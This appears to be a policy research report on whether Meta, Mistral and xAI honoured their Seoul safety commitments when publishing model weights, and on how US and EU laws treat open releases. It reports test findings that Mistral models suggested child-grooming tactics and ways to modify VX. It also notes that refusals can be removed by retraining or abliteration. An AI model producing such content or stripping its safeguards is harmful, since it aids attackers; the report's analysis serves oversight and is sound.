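Three days before it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta launched a better model, Muse Wonder. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) presents Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its API. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Meta had not said at launch whether it would publish the weights.

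Wang soon explained why Meta kept the model closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Both reasons are vague in this second-hand account. "Security" could refer to misuse or to rivals copying the model, and "performance" could mean that Meta wants to keep its technical lead.

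If Meta follows this as a general rule, Muse Wonder did not need to fail a safety test to stay closed. Meta would decide whether to release a model, at least at first, based on its rank among Meta's own products. The rule may still make the public safer, since a company's newest model is usually its most capable and the one it understands least. But a delay only helps if Meta uses the time to test the model for open release. Otherwise the rule would let Meta release even a dangerous model once its successor arrives.

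The decision seems to conflict with some of Zuckerberg's arguments. He had suggested on a podcast, Kitson reports, that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Meta could reply that Muse Wonder is not secret because customers can use it, but customers can also use the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed approach Zuckerberg had criticised in August.

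### The framework, business strategy and Chinese competition

Under the framework, Meta could not properly have published Muse Spark's weights in April, but that probably isn't why it withheld them. Section 2.1.1 requires Meta to state early on how it plans to deploy a model and then design tests to match. In the April report, Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It therefore seems to have planned and tested for a closed release, rather than testing for an open one and finding the model too dangerous.

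Safety could have influenced the plan itself. Zuckerberg had said a year earlier that Meta would need to be careful, and anyone developing a strong model in 2026 could expect it to do well on biology tests. But the commercial reasons were at least as strong. Meta had spent billions of dollars on researchers and wanted to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for business customers. Once it planned to sell access to its models, Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open release cost Meta no revenue no longer applied.

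Several hosting companies, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, offered Muse Spark Open from the first day, so customers could use it without paying for Meta's API. That lost revenue was easier to accept when Meta had Muse Wonder to sell, and the licence's commercial terms may recover some of it. Releasing Muse Wonder's weights for free would have undercut a product that Meta had only just put on sale.

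Competition from China best explains why Meta released the weights of version 1.2. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (a model from the American start-up Reflection), more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He thinks the October releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Wang told reporters that he expected open-source AI to dominate and wanted it to remain centred in the United States. He also expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomed this.

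Meta's August promise to give away its most advanced model makes sense if the company wanted developers to build on American open models and saw Chinese ones getting ahead. A company that cared only about sales, or mainly about caution, would not have made that promise. But Meta published version 1.2 only after launching two stronger models, so it gave up less than it had seemed to offer.

Kitson also mentions an exemption in the EU AI Act for open-source models, but this is unlikely to have mattered much. As The Next Web explains, the exemption requires a fully open licence and does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Muse Spark Open's commercial terms probably mean that its licence is not open enough to qualify.

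Meta's business motives don't show that its safety conclusion was wrong. A company can have commercial reasons to publish a model and still test it honestly and find it safe enough. But Meta had good reasons to want a favourable result in October, and its own executives judged whether the model had passed.

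## Did Mistral AI and xAI meet their pledges when they released weights?

Mistral broke its promise to publish a safety framework, and xAI finished a weak one six months late. There is no evidence that either company released the weights of a model that exceeded a threshold it had set. Mistral has no public threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it crossed one. When xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, the model was probably too old for the Commitments to cover.

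The table covers both the strict reading of "frontier AI" (models that match the world's best) and the loose one (a developer's own best model). The last column includes only results relevant to severe risks, such as weapons or major cyberattacks.

| Model | Weights published | Frontier AI (strict)? | Frontier AI (loose)? | Framework in force? | Published risk results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Debatable | Yes | No, but not yet due | None known |
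| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | No | No | Yes, for a few days | None known |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | No | Probably | No | None known |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | No | Probably not | No | None known |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | No | Probably | No | None known |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | No | Yes | No | Hacking scores and refusal rates |

Mistral has also published many smaller or more specialised models. The latest, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, was Clipstral, a 1.24-billion-parameter model for searching images, video and text, released around the start of December 2026. It isn't a general-purpose model, so the Commitments don't apply to it on any reading.

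### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral's framework was due at the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, METR still listed the company among the signatories without one, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged it to publish "a full safety framework and governance structure". Mistral does not appear to have done so since.

The institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies, with an overall F and a score of 0.33. Mistral got an F in five of the six areas and a D- for sharing information. It also didn't answer the institute's survey, where companies could describe practices they hadn't made public. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, so Mistral may do more than the grade suggests. The evidence also only runs to early June 2026, before Large 4 was released.

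Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, and companies much further from the frontier than Mistral, such as Naver, did so. This weakens Mistral's best excuse, which is that, on the strict reading, it had no frontier model and therefore nothing to write a framework about.

The excuse also fits poorly with how Mistral describes its products. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* quotes the company calling that model "frontier-class", and ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, which tracks the company's documentation changes, lists Large 3, Medium 3.5 and even Small 4 as "frontier generalist" models. Including Small 4 suggests that Mistral uses the word "frontier" mostly for marketing. Still, a company that uses the word to attract customers should at least explain why it doesn't think the Commitments apply.

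European rules may be part of the explanation. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI* in the Europe Alternatives directory. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for a safety framework only from developers of models with "systemic risk". On its legal site, Mistral classifies both Large 3 and Medium 3.5 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". If Mistral believes neither model poses systemic risk, it would see no duty under the Code to write a framework for them.

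Mistral does not appear to have published any framework it wrote under the Code. In any case, the Seoul promise did not depend on European law, and its deadline passed five months before Mistral signed the Code.

Mistral can produce regulatory documents. EU law requires developers to summarise their training data, and AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), which assesses one of Mistral's summaries, found that the company had updated it on 31 July 2026. A short framework with a few thresholds would not be much harder to write, although deciding on the thresholds might be.

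### What Mistral says about risk

According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. They emphasise the danger of depending on foreign technology instead. In a white paper on European policy, Mistral calls for a "self-reliant AI powerhouse" and simpler regulation.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, made a similar case when the company published Large 4's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry about losing access to closed models, as happened to users of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Stock said that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

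That benefits hospitals and banks, but criminals get the same benefit, so Stock's argument is also a good reason to finish the risk assessment before release.

Stock also argued that defenders need open models because closed ones sometimes refuse legitimate security work. Hugging Face's experience after its July breach supports this argument. Outsiders cannot tell from any of this how much risk Mistral would accept in exchange for these benefits.

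### Testing before Large 4

Mistral published very little that would help anyone judge the severe risks of its earlier models. The Future of Life Institute, which assessed Large 3 as the company's flagship, put Mistral among the developers with "little to no substance to assess" on risk testing.

On NVIDIA's platform, the testing data for Large 3 is marked "undisclosed". NVIDIA's *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* refers readers to Mistral's card for benchmark results and says that developers who build the model into a product need to test it further. That is reasonable advice for a business, but it doesn't replace an assessment of what an attacker could do with the weights.

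Outside tests have had mixed results. Davies (2025) reported in May that an American security firm had found serious problems in two Mistral models that handle both images and text. The models suggested ways to persuade a child to meet for sex and to modify the nerve agent VX so that it would last longer in the environment.

The VX result concerns the kind of harm the Seoul thresholds are meant to address. It shows that the models' refusals were weak, but not that the chemistry was correct or that it would have helped someone who could already make VX. Under paragraph I, the sensible response would have been to test how much the models knew about chemical weapons.

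MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, reports a better result for Mistral. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates the November 2024 version of Mistral Large "Very Good" on a French safety benchmark that includes questions about weapons. But MLCommons tested the model with a filter on its answers, so the rating is much better evidence about a hosted service than about an open release.

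Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Mistral removes hazardous material from its training data, which is one of the few safeguards that hold up fairly well after release. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of Stanford CRFM's comparison of AI developers, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. It quotes Mistral as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral could keep its sources secret and still say whether it had filtered out, for example, detailed work on dangerous pathogens.

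### Mistral Large 4

Mistral took more visible care with Large 4, its largest model, which has a trillion parameters. On 6 October 2026 Mistral made the model available through an API and promised the weights by the end of the month. It said that in the meantime cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" for dangerous behaviour.

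That was a good way to prepare for an open release, and involving outsiders and governments partly meets paragraph I. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that the weights were due on 27 October. Mistral published them on 29 October.

The process had two weaknesses. Before the testing was over, Mistral had already promised to release the weights, without saying publicly what result would change its mind. It also kept training the model after the testers received it at the start of October. Nolan reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. The version people could download was noticeably more capable than the one the testers had received, and it is unclear whether they also tested the final version.

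Mistral does not appear to have published what the testers found, or any test of whether Large 4 could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But it published a good deal about the model's security skills, mainly as a selling point. Large 4 solved 93% of the hacking exercises in Cybench and scored 82%, more than any other model, on a test of reproducing and then fixing a real software flaw. Mistral notes that some leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse to do it.

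Mistral is right that such refusals hinder defenders, who need to reproduce flaws. But attackers need to reproduce them too, and a model that readily does this for a company's security team will often do it for someone pretending to work on one.

Mistral answers that the model can distinguish defensive requests from malicious ones. When it released the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed that such rates do little to predict how a model will respond after someone retrains it.

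Meta was more cautious about Muse Spark 1.1, which had almost the same Cybench score. Cybench alone is a poor guide to real attacks, and Large 4 may well be safe enough to publish. But Meta has a framework for what should happen after a worrying score on simple exercises, and Mistral has published no equivalent.

### Did Mistral have to withhold Large 4?

On the strict reading, Large 4 was probably not a frontier model, because it was far behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis' general index. Stock told Nolan that Mistral had trained the model on a 10-megawatt computing cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use", which makes the gap unsurprising.

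Large 4 did roughly match GLM-5.3 at coding, but it scored lower overall, and GLM-5.3 was itself well short of the leaders.

Mistral could also argue that Large 4 added little to what attackers could already download. In Mistral's own chart, Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind two other open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%), although Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But the argument covers only hacking, and it would be more convincing if Mistral had retrained all three models before comparing them.

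On the loose reading, the Commitments covered Large 4 because it was Mistral's most capable model. Paragraph II therefore required a threshold, but Mistral had not published one, so outsiders can't judge whether the release met paragraph IV. The exceptions in paragraph VII might permit withholding a working attack that the testers had discovered, but they don't permit withholding every threshold.

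Because Mistral set no threshold for hacking, critics can show only that it failed to publish a framework. If the company had set one and Large 4 had crossed it, they could make the more serious accusation that Mistral knowingly published a model it considered too dangerous.

### xAI's framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish a framework, but in stages. The draft it issued in February 2025 covered only future models, so it set no limits for any model that xAI was already offering. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates the later Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline.

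In 2026, xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. Outsiders could at least check whether a model met that limit, but it suited hosted models better than open ones because the test measures a model's behavior, which anyone with the weights can change.

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's framework a D in July 2026. Its reviewers found some useful threat modelling, but no one with clear authority to make decisions and no oversight body. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a deployment decision. That criticism is somewhat harsh on the version with the MASK limit, which made deployment conditional on a result, but fair to the vaguer wording that replaced it.

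xAI's overall grade was an F, with a score of 0.65. It fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey. The reviewers also criticised gaps in its testing, including the lack of any data on whether its models could automate AI research.

Even so, xAI has published more about its hosted models than Mistral has about its open ones. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the August framework, says that the model's biology skills "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and that it is also strong in chemistry. Outside testers found it worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. xAI did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities. It judged the risk of malicious use to be generally low, citing existing controls on the spread of weapons.

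A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported tests for potential abuse, worrying tendencies and skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. These cards count in xAI's favour under paragraphs I and VII. But some of Grok 4's safeguards were in its system prompt, the instructions that xAI adds to each conversation. Anyone who runs published weights can delete those instructions, so xAI could not rely on them in an open release.

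### Grok 2.5

A few days after finishing its framework, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5. Musk described it as the company's best model of 2024, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The download was about 500 gigabytes, and Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* says that running the model takes eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. Most home users don't have that hardware, but a company, a university or a criminal with enough money could rent it.

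The licence allows free use for research and other non-commercial purposes, and forbids using Grok to train other large models. These terms protect xAI's business more than the public, since someone planning an attack is unlikely to obey them. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records that xAI released only the finished model, not the base model it was made from. This makes misuse slightly harder, because base models usually haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can get a similar result by fine-tuning the finished model.

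xAI has a strong defence under the Commitments. By August 2025 it had released both Grok 3 and Grok 4, so Grok 2.5 was neither level with the world's best models nor the best that xAI had. Both readings of "frontier AI" exclude it. There is also no known test result suggesting that it was dangerous enough to cross a reasonable threshold.

The pledge has a gap, though. In 2024, when Grok 2.5 was xAI's best model, the company had no framework. Its February 2025 draft applied only to future models, and by the time xAI finished the framework, Grok 2.5 was out of date. xAI therefore never had a framework that it was obliged to apply to Grok 2.5. This could happen without xAI breaking the Commitments, because they gave signatories until February 2025 to write a framework and never mention older models.

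xAI could have removed most of the doubt cheaply. It had just tested Grok 4's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, so it could have given Grok 2.5 the same questions and published the scores with the weights. If the older model was far below the experts, a paragraph saying so would have been enough. If it was close to them, xAI would have had a reason to retrain it and test it again before release. No such results for Grok 2.5 appear to be public.

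Some of the known problems with Grok were less severe. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* notes that earlier versions had produced hateful and conspiratorial answers, which xAI then tried to fix. xAI can't make such fixes to other people's copies of Grok 2.5.

### The promise to open Grok 3

When Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5, he said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026, as that period was ending, he replied "Yes" when asked on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 open, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). It is unclear whether xAI has published the weights since.

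TechBriefly describes a pattern in which xAI opens an older model once a newer one is stable, starting with Grok 1 in 2024. The delay gives outsiders time to find problems in the hosted version before the weights are released. However, Musk's six-month timeline did not depend on the result of a test.

Grok 3 also deserves more care than Grok 2.5 did. xAI trained it on about 200,000 processors, and it came immediately before Grok 4, which beat human experts in biology by a wide margin. Grok 3 may be considerably weaker than Grok 4, but xAI would need to check. The Commitments probably wouldn't require that check, because Grok 3 was already a year old and behind newer xAI models when Musk repeated the promise. xAI could still apply its own framework by retraining Grok 3 as an attacker might and publishing the results before it releases the weights.

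## Do later laws and pledges restrict open-weight release?

No law or pledge since the Seoul summit sets a fixed level of risk above which publishing a model's weights is illegal. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company can break the law by releasing weights that it had to withhold under its own framework. The EU goes further by letting the European Commission step in against a dangerous model. The voluntary texts of 2026 add very little on open weights.

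| Law | In force | Models it mainly targets | Maximum penalty | Can it stop an open release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Over 10^26 training operations | $1 million per violation | Only through the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 training operations | $1 million, then $3 million | Only through the company's own framework, or if a filing is missing |
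| Illinois' SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Nearly the same definitions | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably only through the company's own framework |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Over 10^25 training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the Commission acts |

### From voluntary frameworks to law

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) made the central idea of the Seoul pledge a legal duty. According to its findings, major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but some reported too little to protect the public. A "large frontier developer" must now write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, and reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model. The amended law in New York State Assembly's *An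 Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of these requirements, but companies must describe their practices "in detail".

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts regardless of who asks for it. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

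That wording leaves out much of what worries people about open weights. A criminal who downloads a model and closely directs it through an attack on a hospital network is supervising it, so the attack arguably falls outside the definition no matter how much damage it does. Meta and OpenAI cover this kind of misuse in their frameworks, but the two states don't clearly require companies to do so.

The laws are stricter than several company frameworks about whether a developer can take similar models into account. They exclude the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount the risk from information in a textbook, but not from information available only through a rival's open model.

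### Does "deploy" include a download?

Yes. California law and New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People can do all four with a model they download, rather than just use it as they would through a chatbot. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines deployment similarly.

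The one exception is for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company might try to use it for a research-only licence, since outside researchers evaluate published models. But this would stretch the exception, which seems meant for testers and development partners, and it would not work for a licence that allows commercial use.

California's law also weakens an argument for reading the Seoul promise narrowly. It requires frameworks to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", almost the same phrase as in Seoul, yet it defines "deploy" broadly enough to include publishing weights. Mentioning the security of unreleased weights is therefore compatible with a broad meaning of "deploy", although a 2025 statute can't prove what companies meant in 2024.

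### What companies must publish, and when

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. For open weights, the timing is the most useful part, because a report published after release cannot affect who already has the weights.

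The duty is fairly light. A summary in a model card is enough, so Meta might not have had to finish its full report on Muse Spark Open before publishing the weights. Publication is only required "at the same time" as release, so outsiders have no chance to object beforehand. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years, which the Seoul text does not require.

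Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers claims like Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open met the company's thresholds for release. If Meta had known this was false, California's attorney general could sue.

Incident reporting rules suit open models less well. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. A company that hosts its model may find an incident in its logs, but the publisher of an open model might first learn of it from news reports.

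### Making a company keep its own rules

The laws come closest to restricting open release when they penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If Meta openly released a model the law covers without first doing the retraining its framework requires, it would risk a penalty as well as bad publicity.

Enforcement depends on how precisely the framework is written. A prosecutor could show fairly easily that a company skipped a test it had promised, but it would be much harder to show that its safeguards weren't "appropriate". Companies therefore have a new reason to avoid specific numerical limits. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty about six months after California's law took effect, though nothing shows that the law was the cause.

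A company can also change the framework without needing anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer's framework forbids publishing a model that solves 75% of a set of hacking exercises, and its new model solves 80%. It could raise the limit to 85% on Monday, publish the weights on Tuesday, and explain the change up to 30 days after making it. The transparency report would still have to summarise the assessment on Tuesday, so an attentive reader might notice the change.

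The fines are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and only the state attorneys general can bring these cases. New York has at least begun to prepare. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on 18 November that Letitia James had announced a team to enforce the law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that developers could begin registering that month.

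New York does forbid large developers to deploy a frontier model in one situation, when they have not filed a current disclosure statement or have not paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, but not how dangerous the model is. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, adds a requirement for third-party audits starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the audits as going beyond what the other two states require. An auditor with enough access could find out whether a company did the retraining its framework calls for, which outsiders usually have to take on trust.

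### The ban that New York dropped

New York nearly enacted a real limit on release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, would also have required developers to explain how their tests assessed whether someone could modify the model in a way that made critical harm more likely. This requirement was well suited to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can modify them.

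Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the old article with one modelled closely on California's SB 53. It contains neither the ban nor the requirement to test for modification. California had likewise passed SB 53 after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch".

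Some arguments for dropping the ban are reasonable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The phrase "unreasonable risk" is also vague, and a developer can't foresee everything that strangers will do with its weights, so a cautious company might have kept a harmless model closed.

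But transparency works mainly by letting people react to what they learn, and the most useful reaction, withdrawing the model, is impossible once its weights are published. A ban limited to open releases, with a defence for companies that had done serious worst-case fine-tuning, would have answered much of the objection about vagueness. Companies seem unlikely to accept such a ban voluntarily. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to stop a release automatically if the model had not passed independent safety tests (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).

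### Which open models do the state laws reach?

The California and New York laws probably cover very few open-weight models, because their computing threshold is high. Both states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Unlike the Seoul definition, this threshold is fixed, so a model stays in scope when rivals overtake it.

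OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Even at a generous 10^15 operations a second per processor, that is about 8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. These laws would therefore not have required a transparency report for gpt-oss-120b, the open model whose release OpenAI tested most thoroughly.

Muse Spark Open may also fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, by a common rule of thumb. With 42 billion active parameters, the model would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, while open developers have typically reported tens of trillions. The estimate is rough because reinforcement learning could add a lot of compute.

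Distillation widens the gap, because the laws count the computing used to train the small model and do not mention the computing used to train the larger model it learns from. The National Law Review reports that New York's original bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition leaves them out.

The framework duty and the main penalties also apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. 張 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies the New York law covers. xAI is probably covered too. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have revenue well above the threshold, but the law covers each of them only if it has trained, or started training, a large enough model.

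New York's law can cover foreign developers, since it applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and people there can download publicly released weights. But the five signatories that publish their best weights without a framework may well fall outside the state laws. Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute may miss either the revenue test or the frontier-model test, while IBM has the revenue but publishes mostly modest models. The state laws mostly make frameworks compulsory for companies that already had them.

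### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority a "deployer", which is close to how open developers describe downloaders. But a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, and the Act's recitals list direct download as one way to do that. Supplying the model for free also counts if it is part of a commercial activity.

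Article 53 exempts developers of some open models from having to give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and to companies building on the model. To qualify, according to The Next Web, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that doesn't ban commercial use or limit the number of users. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

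The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whatever the licence. This limit is sensible because publishing a model gives outsiders much of the information the paperwork would have contained, but does not reduce any danger the model poses.

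The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it should cover more open models. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would reach it after about 40 trillion tokens, while gpt-oss-120b would still be just below it. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if they are capable enough.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which the three American states cannot do. It can fine a company that refuses. For open weights, this power would be much more useful before a release than after it.

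### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Eight Seoul signatories had signed all of it by August 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI), and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to The Next Web. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

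For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter has a provision very close to the Seoul promise. A company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and goes ahead with developing a model or putting it on the market only if the risk meets them. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk, which can mean restricting the model or keeping it off the market. This covers publishing weights, because offering a model for download puts it on the market. The chapter also calls for testing that draws out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, and mentions fine-tuning as one method. For an open release, this suggests testing with worst-case fine-tuning.

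The Code deals with similar models more carefully than most company frameworks do. A company can skip some steps, including independent outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full risk process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests and have no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. A hosted model is a poor reference for an open release because the open release loses the filters and account bans, which could foreseeably raise the risk.

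The availability of other models matters more in the Code's rules on theft. A company need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it does not give the company permission to publish the model.

### The pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies that had already signed the Seoul commitments (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits, with a board-level committee to review progress. The controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and to stop it from hacking other systems, which a company can do for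 models it runs itself. Nothing in the article concerns publishing weights, although Meta and NVIDIA both publish them.

President Trump called the plan "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The board committee could still help with open releases if companies showed it the test results before releasing the weights.

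The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) addresses open weights directly, in terms more specific than anything in the Seoul commitments. In it, frontier developers acknowledge the risk from people removing safeguards, "including abliteration" (editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing). They also acknowledge that it matters to deal with this risk without giving up what makes open weights useful.

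But the developers only "acknowledge" this, whereas elsewhere in the declaration they "commit" to steps such as disclosing a model's known risks and building ways to shut down models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. The five Seoul signatories that signed the declaration are Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral signed eleven days after publishing Large 4, and nothing in the declaration would clearly have stopped that release. Hugging Face also signed, which could matter more in practice because it hosts many of the altered models that people upload, although the declaration does not call for it to remove them.

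In the APEC statement, issued earlier, on 23 July, ministers from 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Seventeen of the 20 Seoul signatories are based in those economies. The reported text encourages open development but sets no test for a release and places no duty on any company.

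### If a signatory published a dangerous model

Suppose a signatory retrains its new model, finds that the model would substantially help a novice make a pathogen, and publishes the weights anyway. The company would probably be breaking its Seoul commitments if the model counted as frontier AI and the risk exceeded the company's threshold, but nobody could penalise it for doing so.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer could face a fine of up to $1 million for a release that its own framework ruled out. If the framework was vague enough to allow the release, and the company honestly summarised its findings when it released the model, it might not have violated the law. SB 53 doesn't require a framework from companies below its revenue threshold or a report for models below its computing threshold. New York will treat the company in much the same way from January, with higher fines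 for repeat violations.

The EU could act even if the company's own rules allowed the release. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would be legally required to mitigate it, and the Commission could demand that the company withdraw the model. For a company of Meta's size, a fine of 3% of turnover would be billions of dollars, a much stronger deterrent than the American fines. But the Act does not say in advance how much help with a pathogen is too much. The developer makes that judgement first, and people could have copied the weights before the Commission disagreed.

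## Did signing change any decision to release weights?

No public evidence shows that signing the Commitments changed whether or when a company published a model's weights. The best candidates are two decisions by Meta and one by OpenAI, but the evidence does not link any of them to the pledge. The evidence that signing led some companies to write safety frameworks is much stronger.

### What would count as evidence

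A pledge changes a release only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. Nobody can observe what Meta would have done if it had never signed, so the argument has to rest on things that outsiders can check. A convincing case would have four features:

- the company withheld, delayed or altered a release of weights
- it gave its framework as the reason
- it had that framework because of the Commitments
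- it had no other reason that would have led to the same decision.

The pledge could have affected decisions without meeting this standard. A company that drops an open release at the planning stage doesn't need to announce it, and a framework may influence executives who never mention it. The lack of a clear case is therefore only weak evidence that the pledge had no effect. But under a looser standard, every cautious decision a signatory makes would count as an effect of the pledge.

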